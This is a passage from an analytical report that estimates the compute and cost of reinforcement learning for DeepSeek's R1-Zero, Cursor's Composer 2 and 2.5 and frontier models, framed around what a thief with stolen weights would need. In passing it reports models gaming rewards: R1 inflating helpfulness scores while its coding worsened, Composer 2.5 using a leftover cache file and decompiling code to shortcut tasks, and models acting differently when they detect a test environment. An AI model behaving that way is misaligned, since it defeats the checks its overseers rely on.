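For R1-Zero, 3% is, if anything, too high. DeepSeek used 512 chips, so each chip worked on an average of 16 answers per cycle. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to the public at about 50 tokens a second per request. At that speed, 16 answers would use 6% of a chip's peak at the start of the cycle, and less as the shorter answers finish.

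The longest answers delay each cycle, because DeepSeek's software finished generating before it loaded the models for the next phase. At 50 tokens a second, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 tokens takes 22. DeepSeek reports that the whole run took 198 hours, an average of 18 minutes per cycle. If one answer in every cycle reached the limit, waiting for those answers would take about 143 of the 198 hours. The real figure is probably lower, since DeepSeek sped up the longest answers with a technique that drafts several tokens at once. Even so, generation could have used most of the chip time.

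The attention mechanism in DeepSeek's models saves memory but requires extra arithmetic. Erdil calculated that this doubles the compute needed for generation to 4 FLOP per active parameter when the text is about 4,000 tokens long. Generation would then make up a third of the FLOP instead of a fifth.

### The estimate from outside

The first version of DeepSeek's paper gave neither the cost of R1-Zero nor the number of answers per update. Erdil had to reconstruct both shortly after the release. From the paper's figures he read off about 8,000 updates and an average answer of about 4,000 tokens. For the rest he borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, which had used 1,024 questions per update and 64 answers to each:

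8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

He counted 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 4 for generation and 4 for the backward pass. With 37 billion active parameters, his total was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This count assumes that training can reuse the forward pass from generation. In practice, generation doesn't keep the intermediate values that training needs, so the software has to run a second forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

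To estimate the cost, he assumed that RL would use the chips as efficiently as V3's pre-training had, at 23% of their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. The RL would then have taken about 490,000 hours on H800s, the export version of the H100, and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. V3's pre-training used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.66 million H800-hours and cost $5.3 million, so the RL would have cost nearly 20% as much.

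Erdil checked the $1 million estimate against DeepSeek's prices. Generating 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million at the full price of $1.10 per million tokens and $600,000 at the discounted price, so the estimate looked reasonable. But the check, like the estimate, assumed 2 trillion tokens, so it couldn't reveal a mistake in the number of answers. Erdil named that number as the biggest source of uncertainty, though he had in mind an error of a factor of two. A later Epoch AI article on how far reasoning training could grow repeated the estimate and used it as a baseline for OpenAI's o1, about which far less is public.

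### What DeepSeek reported

The Nature article's supplementary information contains a cost table:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The hours match the hardware Guo and colleagues describe. They trained R1-Zero on 64 servers with eight H800s each for about 198 hours, and 512 chips × 198 hours is 101,376 chip-hours. For R1 they used the same chips for "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours". The table uses 80 hours, and four full days would add about 8,000 chip-hours.

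The first section's conversion can also turn GPU-hours into FLOP. At 5 to 20% utilisation, R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours correspond to 1.8 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and all 147,000 GPU-hours correspond to 2.6 × 10²² to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP.

Erdil's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero can't be right if the reported hours are correct. Running at full theoretical speed for 198 hours, 512 H800s could perform only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the faster version of the chip could reach about 7.2 × 10²³. To match Erdil's figure, the chips would have had to run at more than 80% of their 8-bit peak throughout, and no real run comes close to that.

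### Why the estimates differ

The main reason is that each update used 512 answers, while Erdil had assumed 65,536. The next table compares his assumptions for R1-Zero with the settings DeepSeek later disclosed. The average answer length is still uncertain. Erdil put it at 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 updates, rising to about 8,000 tokens by the end. When DeepSeek later collected reasoning examples from R1's first RL stage, the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming examples about 7,400. A range of 4,000 to 8,000 therefore seems reasonable.

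| | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per update | 65,536 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Average length in tokens | 4,000 | 4,000–8,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21–43 billion |
| FLOP | 6 × 10²³ | 0.8–1.6 × 10²² |
| H800-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $1 million | $202,000 |

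Erdil's FLOP figure is 40 to 80 times too high by this account, but his cost is only about five times too high, because he also overestimated how fast the chips would run. The speed he assumed was 35% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek's hours and settings imply that R1-Zero achieved only 2 to 4%, which is below even the range that Denain and Wu use in their main text.

Utilisation was so low that generation must have taken most of the run. If the chips ran at 25% of peak while they processed finished answers and updated the weights, that work took 7 to 14% of the 198 hours. The rest went on generating answers, waiting for the longest ones to finish, and moving models in and out of the chips' memory.

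DeepSeek's figure deserves more trust than Epoch AI's because DeepSeek ran the job and published its settings, while Erdil had to borrow the most important setting from another project. The figure is still the company's own account, and DeepSeek has some reason to make its costs look low. Nature's referees could check whether the numbers were consistent, but presumably couldn't check the cluster's logs. However, the disclosed settings require so little computation that the reported hours are, if anything, surprisingly high. To hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to misstate the number of updates or answers as well as the hours.

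Guo and colleagues write that the 10,400 updates covered the training questions 1.6 times. At 32 questions per update, that would require a set of 208,000 questions, but they list fewer than 90,000 of the kind used for R1-Zero. If the 1.6 is right and the list is complete, the run generated less than half as many answers as the table shows, and Epoch AI's estimate was even further off.

The chip-hours are more certain than any FLOP figure, which depends on the average length of the answers. The best guess for R1-Zero is around 1 or 2 × 10²² FLOP. The run used about 0.5% as many FLOP as V3's pre-training and 4% as many chip-hours, both far below the 20% in Epoch AI's estimate. The two percentages differ because an H800-hour spent on RL produced about a tenth as many useful operations as one spent on pre-training.

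### What the run bought

At the start of training, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. After training, R1-Zero solved 77.9%, and 86.7% when it could try each problem repeatedly and submit its most common answer. The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built from the same base. The scores were competitive with OpenAI's o1 in early 2025, but newer models have since passed them.

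| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

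The gains were largest where a program could check the answers quickly, and general knowledge hardly changed. R1-Zero was also much worse than V3 at following instructions and mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained R1 through a longer sequence of stages. The gain on software faults was small because DeepSeek did little RL on such tasks, since testing a change to a large program takes a long time and slows down the training cycle.

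A thief should expect smaller gains for the same money. V3-Base had never been through large-scale RL, so the easy improvements were still available. Epoch AI notes that accuracy in DeepSeek's and OpenAI's published curves rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the whole industry was spending little on RL and argued that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. R1's $294,000 falls within that range. A frontier model stolen today would already have been through far more RL than R1, and improving it would take harder tasks and longer attempts.

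Fine-tuning on worked examples can also turn a base model into a reasoning model, with less compute than RL. For R1, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning examples written by one of its own RL-trained models, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them for two or three passes. At an average of 5,355 tokens per example, that is 9 to 13 billion tokens of training, or roughly 1,500 to 5,400 H800-hours at 15 to 35% utilisation. R1-Zero's RL took 19 to 66 times as many H800-hours. Erdil concluded that limited fine-tuning on reasoning examples is enough to make a base model a competent reasoner. So a thief with a base model and access to another model's reasoning could get much of R1's ability without a large RL run. RL would matter more to a thief who wanted the stolen model to surpass every model whose reasoning they could copy.

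### What the $294,000 leaves out

The largest expense missing from R1's disclosed cost is the pre-training of V3-Base, which Erdil calculates at $5.3 million, 18 times the disclosed cost. A thief wouldn't have to pay for pre-training, so the disclosed cost is closer to what a thief would spend than to what a developer would.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the base model. RL can only reward right answers that the model already produces occasionally, and Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in V3-Base's training data with making such answers common enough. They also found that the data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which they say they did not add on purpose. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a researcher named Tunstall couldn't completely rule out that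 R1 owed its reasoning to OpenAI's models, but thought that other laboratories' attempts at replication showed the training method was probably good enough without such help.

The questions and the means of scoring answers also cost money. DeepSeek gathered roughly 80,000 questions with checkable answers. It lacked the original tests for 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites, so it used one of its older models to write new tests and checked them against correct and incorrect solutions. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable style. A model then produced more examples in that style, which people checked. For questions without a single right answer, DeepSeek trained two further models to score helpfulness and safety. It had to stop training with these scores early, because after too many updates the model learned to get high helpfulness scores while its programming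 got worse.

The cost table also omits salaries and experiments. DeepSeek first tried the method on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older Nvidia chip. If R1's final training used 9.6 to 22.6% of its research compute, the range Denain and Wu estimated for three other companies, all of that compute would have cost between $1.3 million and $3.1 million.

### Similar runs, and the same run on a larger model

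NVIDIA built Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model, from Meta's published Llama 3.1 405B weights. Its RL stage took 140,000 H100-hours, close to R1's total. Epoch AI converted this to about 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, which now looks too high for RL. At 5 to 20% utilisation, the total would be 2.5 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. Both estimates are less than 1% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B.

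Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed far less compute for RL. Its RL stage had 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. At around 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generated about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI estimated the compute at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 56 H100-hours at 20% utilisation or 225 at 5%. Both models scored well for their time, but their developers had first fine-tuned them on reasoning examples from stronger models (R1 for NVIDIA's and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft's), so the RL only had to improve on what they had already learned.

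Repeating R1-Zero's run on the reference model, which has 32 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, would take about 88,000 H100-hours and cost $130,000 to $260,000. This assumes the same number and length of answers and the same efficiency. The run would take two weeks on 256 H100s, the number NVIDIA used for full fine-tuning of models this size.

The sixteen chips that can comfortably run the reference model would need about seven and a half months for this training run, and could do it only if training an adapter is enough, as Thinking Machines predicts. They might finish sooner than this estimate, because each chip would have 512 answers to work on per cycle instead of 16 and would spend less of its time waiting for the longest one.

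## Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5: another company's weights extended at scale

The coding company Cursor further trained the weights of the reference model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as a well-funded thief might do with stolen weights. It gave them another round of pre-training on code, then reinforcement learning, using very roughly a thousand times as many FLOP in total as R1-Zero's run. Cursor sells the results as Composer 2, released in March 2026, and a successor, Composer 2.5.

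Cursor had permission to use K2.5. Moonshot publishes the model's weights, and it said in a statement that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI's platform as part of "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the company started from an open model because learning to pre-train its own first would have taken a very long time. Further training the open model gave users something useful quickly. A thief would have the same reason to start from finished weights.

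### Two stages of training

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor chose and trained its base model. Cursor compared K2.5 with two other open-weight models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. K2.5 scored highest on questions about software libraries, with 83.2% compared to 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 was better at keeping track of edits to a file and at predicting Cursor's private code. Cursor ignored how well the three models performed as coding agents, because RL can change that drastically.

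The first stage was continued pre-training on data that was mostly code. Cursor spent most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on sequences of 256,000 and finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. According to Cassano, the model was learning about code libraries and common patterns, and the amount of text was close to pre-training scale. Cursor hasn't published the number of tokens.

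To test whether continued pre-training was worth the compute, Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of it, then put each copy through identical RL. The copies that predicted code better before RL scored higher after it. So a thief who wants a model that codes better may get more from RL by continuing pre-training first.

The second stage was RL on programming tasks, in which Cursor updated all the weights. As in R1-Zero's training, the model made several attempts at each task and learned from the differences in their scores. But each attempt was a whole working session in a copy of Cursor's product. The model read files, edited them and ran commands, perhaps over 50 turns, before it received a score. When a session grew too long for the model to hold at once, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. Cassano says some sessions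 ran to millions of tokens this way.

Cursor also dropped the division by the standard deviation from DeepSeek's formula for the advantage. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed and differ only by tiny length penalties, the standard deviation is also tiny, and dividing by it would turn a trivial difference into a strong training signal.

### Estimating the compute

Cursor has disclosed what share of compute went into its own training, but no FLOP count. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, wrote on 20 March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page *介绍 Composer 2.5* puts the share of "additional training and RL" at 85%.

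Turning these shares into FLOP requires an estimate for the base. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. It then continued with about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). NVIDIA's *kimi-k2.5*, a page describing the model, confirms that the second batch came on top of the finished K2 base, so the two counts add up:

6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

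If this was a quarter of Composer 2's total, Cursor added three times as much. If it was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, Cursor added 5.7 times as much. The last column of the table shows the result if Cursor counted only the 15 trillion tokens that turned K2 into K2.5.

| Model | Cursor's share of compute | FLOP added, base = K2 and K2.5 pre-training | FLOP added, base = K2.5's 15 trillion tokens only |
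|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 75% | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

These figures are rough. "About a quarter" could mean 20% or 30%, which would put the first estimate for Composer 2 at 2.3 × 10²⁵ or 1.4 × 10²⁵. Neither base figure includes Moonshot's post-training of K2.5. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, writes that Cursor invested four times the base model's compute. But if the base accounts for about a quarter of the total, as Robinson says, then the total is about four times the base's compute and Cursor added about three times.

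A bigger problem is that Cursor doesn't define "compute", which could mean FLOP, chip-hours or money. RL uses chips inefficiently, so its share of chip-hours is larger than its share of FLOP. Suppose Moonshot's pre-training ran at 25% utilisation and took 6.6 million H100-hours, and Cursor used three times as many hours. If Cursor's continued pre-training covered 15 trillion tokens at the same utilisation and its RL ran at 10%, Cursor would have added only about 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the lower figure in the table.

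The higher figure would also imply a very large RL run. Continued pre-training on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for RL. That is enough for 46 trillion tokens at 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, the count used for R1-Zero. Cursor never trained on the same task twice, so with 100,000 tokens per session and 16 sessions per task, it would have needed 29 million different tasks. Longer sessions or more sessions per task would reduce that number, as would the extra compute that attention takes in long sessions. Even so, a figure near 10²⁵ for Composer 2 seems more plausible than one near 2 × 10²⁵.

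Cursor had enough hardware for either. Moonshot's report on K2.5 is from February 2026 and Composer 2 was out by 20 March, so Cursor probably had the weights for about seven weeks, unless Moonshot gave it early access. At an overall utilisation of 10 to 25%, the range for Composer 2 is equivalent to 10 to 49 million H100-hours, or 8,000 to 42,000 H100s running for seven weeks. Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of AI chips, and it trained on Nvidia's B300s, each more than twice as fast as an H100.

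Renting that many H100-hours would cost between $15 million and $150 million, or 50 to 500 times R1's disclosed cost. Robinson's share covers only the final model, so experiments and abandoned runs would presumably add to the total. These took up most of the research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

Cursor probably repeated at least part of the continued pre-training for Composer 2.5, rather than just training Composer 2 further. *Introducing Composer 2.5* names the same K2.5 checkpoint as the starting point, and Cursor used a different optimizer for that stage. If it repeated everything, the FLOP in the table's two rows do not overlap.

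### What the training bought

Cursor tested K2.5 and its own models in the same software. The table also gives the scores Moonshot reported for K2.5. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, built from its engineers' real coding sessions. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of repairs to real software in several programming languages.

| Test | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
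|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1 (harder tasks) | – | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

By Cursor's measurements, Composer 2 gained 25.3 points over its base model on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On CursorBench, it passed Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and came close to GPT-5.4 (63.9%), which were among the strongest closed models at the time.

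Composer 2's gain over K2.5 shrinks to 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual when measured against Moonshot's own scores for K2.5. Cursor's researchers call the two models' performance on SWE-bench Multilingual similar. The choice of software matters because Composer 2 learned to work with Cursor's tools during RL and K2.5 didn't, so part of the gain is skill with those tools.

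CursorBench favours Composer 2 for the same reason, although it is arguably closer to real work than the public tests. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer. Because the tasks are private, other developers are unlikely to have trained their models on the answers, but outsiders can't check the scores.

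Synopticon Research cites a public test that provides some outside evidence of a real gain. On tasks using Next.js, a framework for building websites, K2.5 scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76%. When the models could consult documentation, Composer 2 reached 95% and Claude 100%. Synopticon Research concludes that access to the right documents may matter as much as the model. If so, a thief could get part of the benefit of extending a model by giving it better information while running it.

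Cursor also looked at whether RL taught the model anything new. If RL only made the model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, its average score would rise, but its best score across several attempts would stay flat. Both rose during Composer 2's training. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. If he is right, a thief can't get the same ability by running the base model more times, at least within the number of attempts Cursor tried.

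All these gains are in programming. Cursor hasn't published scores for other subjects, and Cassano says the aim was to devote the model's limited capacity to software engineering inside Cursor and free its weights from "distractions". Composer 2 may well have got worse at other things. Cursor also started from a model that was well behind the leaders on its own test, so a thief with a leading model would have less room for easy improvement.

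For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and added a way to give feedback in the middle of a session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the system inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and records how this changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. This takes extra computation on the affected turns but teaches the model far more than a single score at the end. Thinking Machines' argument for small adapters in RL depends on each attempt providing very little information, so the argument would be weaker for a run like this one.

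Composer 2.5's gains over Composer 2 were smaller than Composer 2's gains over K2.5 on every test in the table, even though they took nearly twice the compute. This is consistent with each further improvement taking more training, but the comparison is rough because the CursorBench version changed.

Outsiders have tested Composer 2.5 more thoroughly. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it scored 63 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. It cost $0.44 per task on average, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. These results confirm that the finished model was competitive, but they don't measure how much it improved on K2.5.

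### Training in one place, generating in several

Composer 2's training job used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. All the weight updates took place in one cluster. The chips there have to exchange data continually and wait for each other at every step, so they need a very fast network. Such clusters are expensive and hard to find. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI says one twice as big would have been much harder to get.

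Training needs a large cluster for speed rather than memory. Full fine-tuning of a model this size ordinarily takes 16.6 TB of memory, which would fit on about 58 B300s, with some more chips for activations. A team willing to wait much longer could train on a few dozen chips.

Generation doesn't need the fast network, because each session runs independently on a small group of chips. Fireworks AI ran generation for Cursor on clusters in the United States and Europe. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* quotes Cassano's count of three, sometimes four, clusters around the world. The generation clusters downloaded new weights from shared cloud storage and sent finished sessions back, so none of them needed a direct connection to the training cluster.

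When few people were using Composer 1.5, Cursor also generated sessions on the chips that normally served it to customers. Because the same chips switched between running one model and helping to extend another, it is hard to tell the two activities apart from outside.

Training and generation ran at the same time. A session takes five to ten minutes, and sometimes longer. A simple system would alternate between generating sessions and training on them, which Dzhulgakov estimates would leave half the chips idle. R1-Zero's training lost time this way because it had to wait for the longest answers. Cursor's system trains on each session as it finishes, even if the weights have changed since the session began. The machines that generate sessions can also load new weights partway through one. The training data is therefore slightly out of date, but Dzhulgakov considers the lost accuracy small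 compared with the time saved.

It is less clear how many chips generation needs. Generation probably used most of the chip time for R1-Zero, and Dzhulgakov describes a conventional plan that gives it two thirds of the chips. Cassano calls it a myth that RL needs much more computation for generation than for training, and blames inefficient free software. Generating a token takes a third as many FLOP as training on it, so he argues that with perfectly tuned software, generation should need a third as many chips as training, or a quarter of the total. That is a theoretical limit, and Cursor hasn't published its actual split.

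### Why the weight updates are small

Scattered generation works only if new weights reach every cluster quickly. A training step took 5 to 15 minutes, and a full copy of the model is about 1 TB. Sending a full copy to a cluster every ten minutes would require a steady connection of nearly 15 gigabits per second.

Cursor sends only the differences between successive versions of the weights. RL changes each weight very slightly at every step, and the 16-bit format stores only two or three significant digits. So a weight's 16-bit value stays the same until enough changes accumulate in a more precise copy to move it to the next value. Fireworks AI found that more than 98% of the 16-bit weights were identical from one version to the next, and that the share was even higher in lower-precision formats.

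In Fireworks AI's example, the average update was 20.3 GiB for a model of 1,024 GiB. Sending that update over ten minutes takes about 0.3 gigabits per second. The system also occasionally sends a complete copy of the model. Fireworks AI reports that the system cuts the data sent over 50 steps by 94%, which implies about two complete copies in that period.

Other accounts give different sizes. Cursor's researchers put each update at "a handful of gigabytes", while Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that an update might be a twentieth of the full model, or about 50 GB. Numerical precision might explain part of the gap, since Cursor used 4-bit numbers for much of the model when generating text.

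The data going back to the training cluster may be larger. In each of about 60 layers, K2.5 routes each token to 8 of 384 parts, and tiny rounding differences can lead the training software to choose different parts from those used in generation. Training would then adjust parts that played no role in the answer. To prevent this, the generation software records every choice and the training software repeats most of them. At two bytes per choice, the record comes to roughly 1 KB per token, or 100 MB for a session of 100,000 tokens. For 512 sessions, the number used for each R1-Zero update, that would be about 50 GB before compression.

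Other companies work the same way as Cursor and Fireworks AI. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* advertises a similar service that updates scattered clusters in under 40 seconds, also without a direct connection to the training chips. Jiang's *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* describes the same approach at the cloud company Modal and says that under 1% of the weights change. These companies all sell such services, so they have a reason to make the process sound easy, but their descriptions agree on how it works.

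### Tasks and the machines to attempt them on

RL on programming also needs somewhere for the model to write and run code. Cursor gave each session its own sandbox, a virtual computer isolated from other machines, with a full set of development tools and a browser. Its platform can manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in each cluster of ordinary processors and start more than 500 a second. Cursor spread the training over several such clusters. The platform also serves Cursor's customers, so its capacity doesn't show how many sandboxes training used at once.

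Even so, the sandboxes require a lot of equipment that R1-Zero's mathematics problems didn't. At one processor core per sandbox, 100,000 sandboxes would fill about 800 servers with 128 cores each. The real number of servers could be lower because Cursor lets sandboxes share cores.

The sandboxes also have to resemble the real product. Cassano says the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment, and then behaves differently and tries tricks to get a higher score. Cursor therefore ran a second copy of its product's servers just for training. A thief who wanted a model that was good at programming in general would not need that copy, but would still need realistic tools and reliable scoring.

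Public code provides much of the raw material for the tasks, which Cursor doesn't buy from specialist companies. Cassano gives the example of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where a team can take a project and have a model install everything the project needs to run. Projects that depend on other services, such as a working database, are harder to set up.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor also made training tasks by having a model remove features from working software. Composer 2.5 had to rebuild the missing feature, and the project's existing tests checked the result. Anyone with public code and a capable model could make such tasks, and a thief would already have the model. Cursor needed a continuous supply of harder tasks because Composer 2.5 began to solve most of the problems it was given during training.

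Generating tasks automatically also created loopholes. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the definition of a function that Cursor had deleted. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor used AI agents to monitor the sessions and catch such shortcuts. If a team missed them, it would be using its compute to train the model to cheat.

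### How outsiders recognised the base

Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement of Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted Kimi's name in references to the underlying model and pressed the company, which then confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Robinson's statement about the quarter share was part of Cursor's response.

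The clue was a name rather than anything about the compute, even though the training probably used thousands of chips for weeks. This is only weak evidence about what an inspector could find, because Cursor wasn't hiding that it trained models and nobody had a particular reason to watch its chips.

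## How much reinforcement learning frontier developers now buy

Cursor started from a model that still had a lot of room to improve. The size of the training run a thief would need to visibly improve a leading closed model depends on how much reinforcement learning (RL) its developer has already done.

### From one per cent to parity

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The gap was even wider for DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as much. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours presumably don't include the compute used to train those models.

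Epoch AI dates the change to around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. In an earlier analysis, it estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on mathematics and science tests. The estimate rests on few models, and part of o1's advantage comes from reasoning for longer before it answers. Still, post-training used so little compute that developers had an obvious reason to do more of it.

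OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, its previous major reasoning model, according to a chart it showed at o3's launch. The chart doesn't specify what kind of compute. Epoch AI interprets the figure as covering only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about 25% of the AIME mathematics problems. A model with that little training in total would probably have solved hardly any.

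Only outside estimates exist for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it with less total compute than GPT-4.5, by doing as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. More post-training would have required more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had time for. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI is less sure, and considers it very possible that o3 used GPT-4.1.

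xAI has made the strongest public claim. It announced that it had spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces a chart from the launch video in July 2025 that suggests Grok 4's RL had about caught up with its pre-training. Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

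The Grok 4 claim is hard to interpret. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training the model took over ten times the processing power of the previous version, but notes that xAI had not described how it built the model. If the two models had equal pre-training and only RL compute grew, rising tenfold to equal pre-training compute, the total less than doubled, so the reported increase can't describe the total. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* also mentions a sixfold gain in training compute efficiency. If xAI counted that gain as part of the tenfold increase, the chip time for RL less than doubled.

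| Model | Compute after pre-training, relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | about 1% | estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% of chip-hours | disclosed by DeepSeek |
| R1-Zero | 4% of chip-hours | disclosed by DeepSeek |
| o3 | about 10% | illustration by Ord, using OpenAI's tenfold increase |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's chart |
| Composer 2 | about 300%, including continued pre-training | Cursor's statement about its share |

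The rows are not strictly comparable. If RL runs at 10% utilisation and pre-training at 25%, RL performs only 40% as many FLOP in the same number of chip-hours.

Composer 2, from March 2026, shows that a company can put most of a model's compute into the stages after pretraining, although Cursor didn't have to pay for the base model. For the large closed models of 2026, parity between RL and pretraining compute is a reasonable guess, but only a guess. In 2025, Epoch AI expected RL compute to reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it expected RL compute to grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year.

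Recent research doesn't settle whether RL's share of training compute should keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes from experiments on small models that RL should get a growing share as the total budget grows. In the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls, and pre-training always gets the largest share. Neither result comes from training runs near frontier scale.

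### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a way to predict what a long RL run will achieve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with eight billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

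R₀ is the model's score before RL, and A is the ceiling, the score it would approach with unlimited compute. C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, B was about 2 in one comparison.

The table applies the formula to an invented model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2.

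| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 20.4% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 23.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 56.0% |
| 10 | 99% | 59.6% |

Tripling the compute from C_mid adds 16 points. Going from three to ten times C_mid adds fewer than four points and uses more compute than all the training before it.

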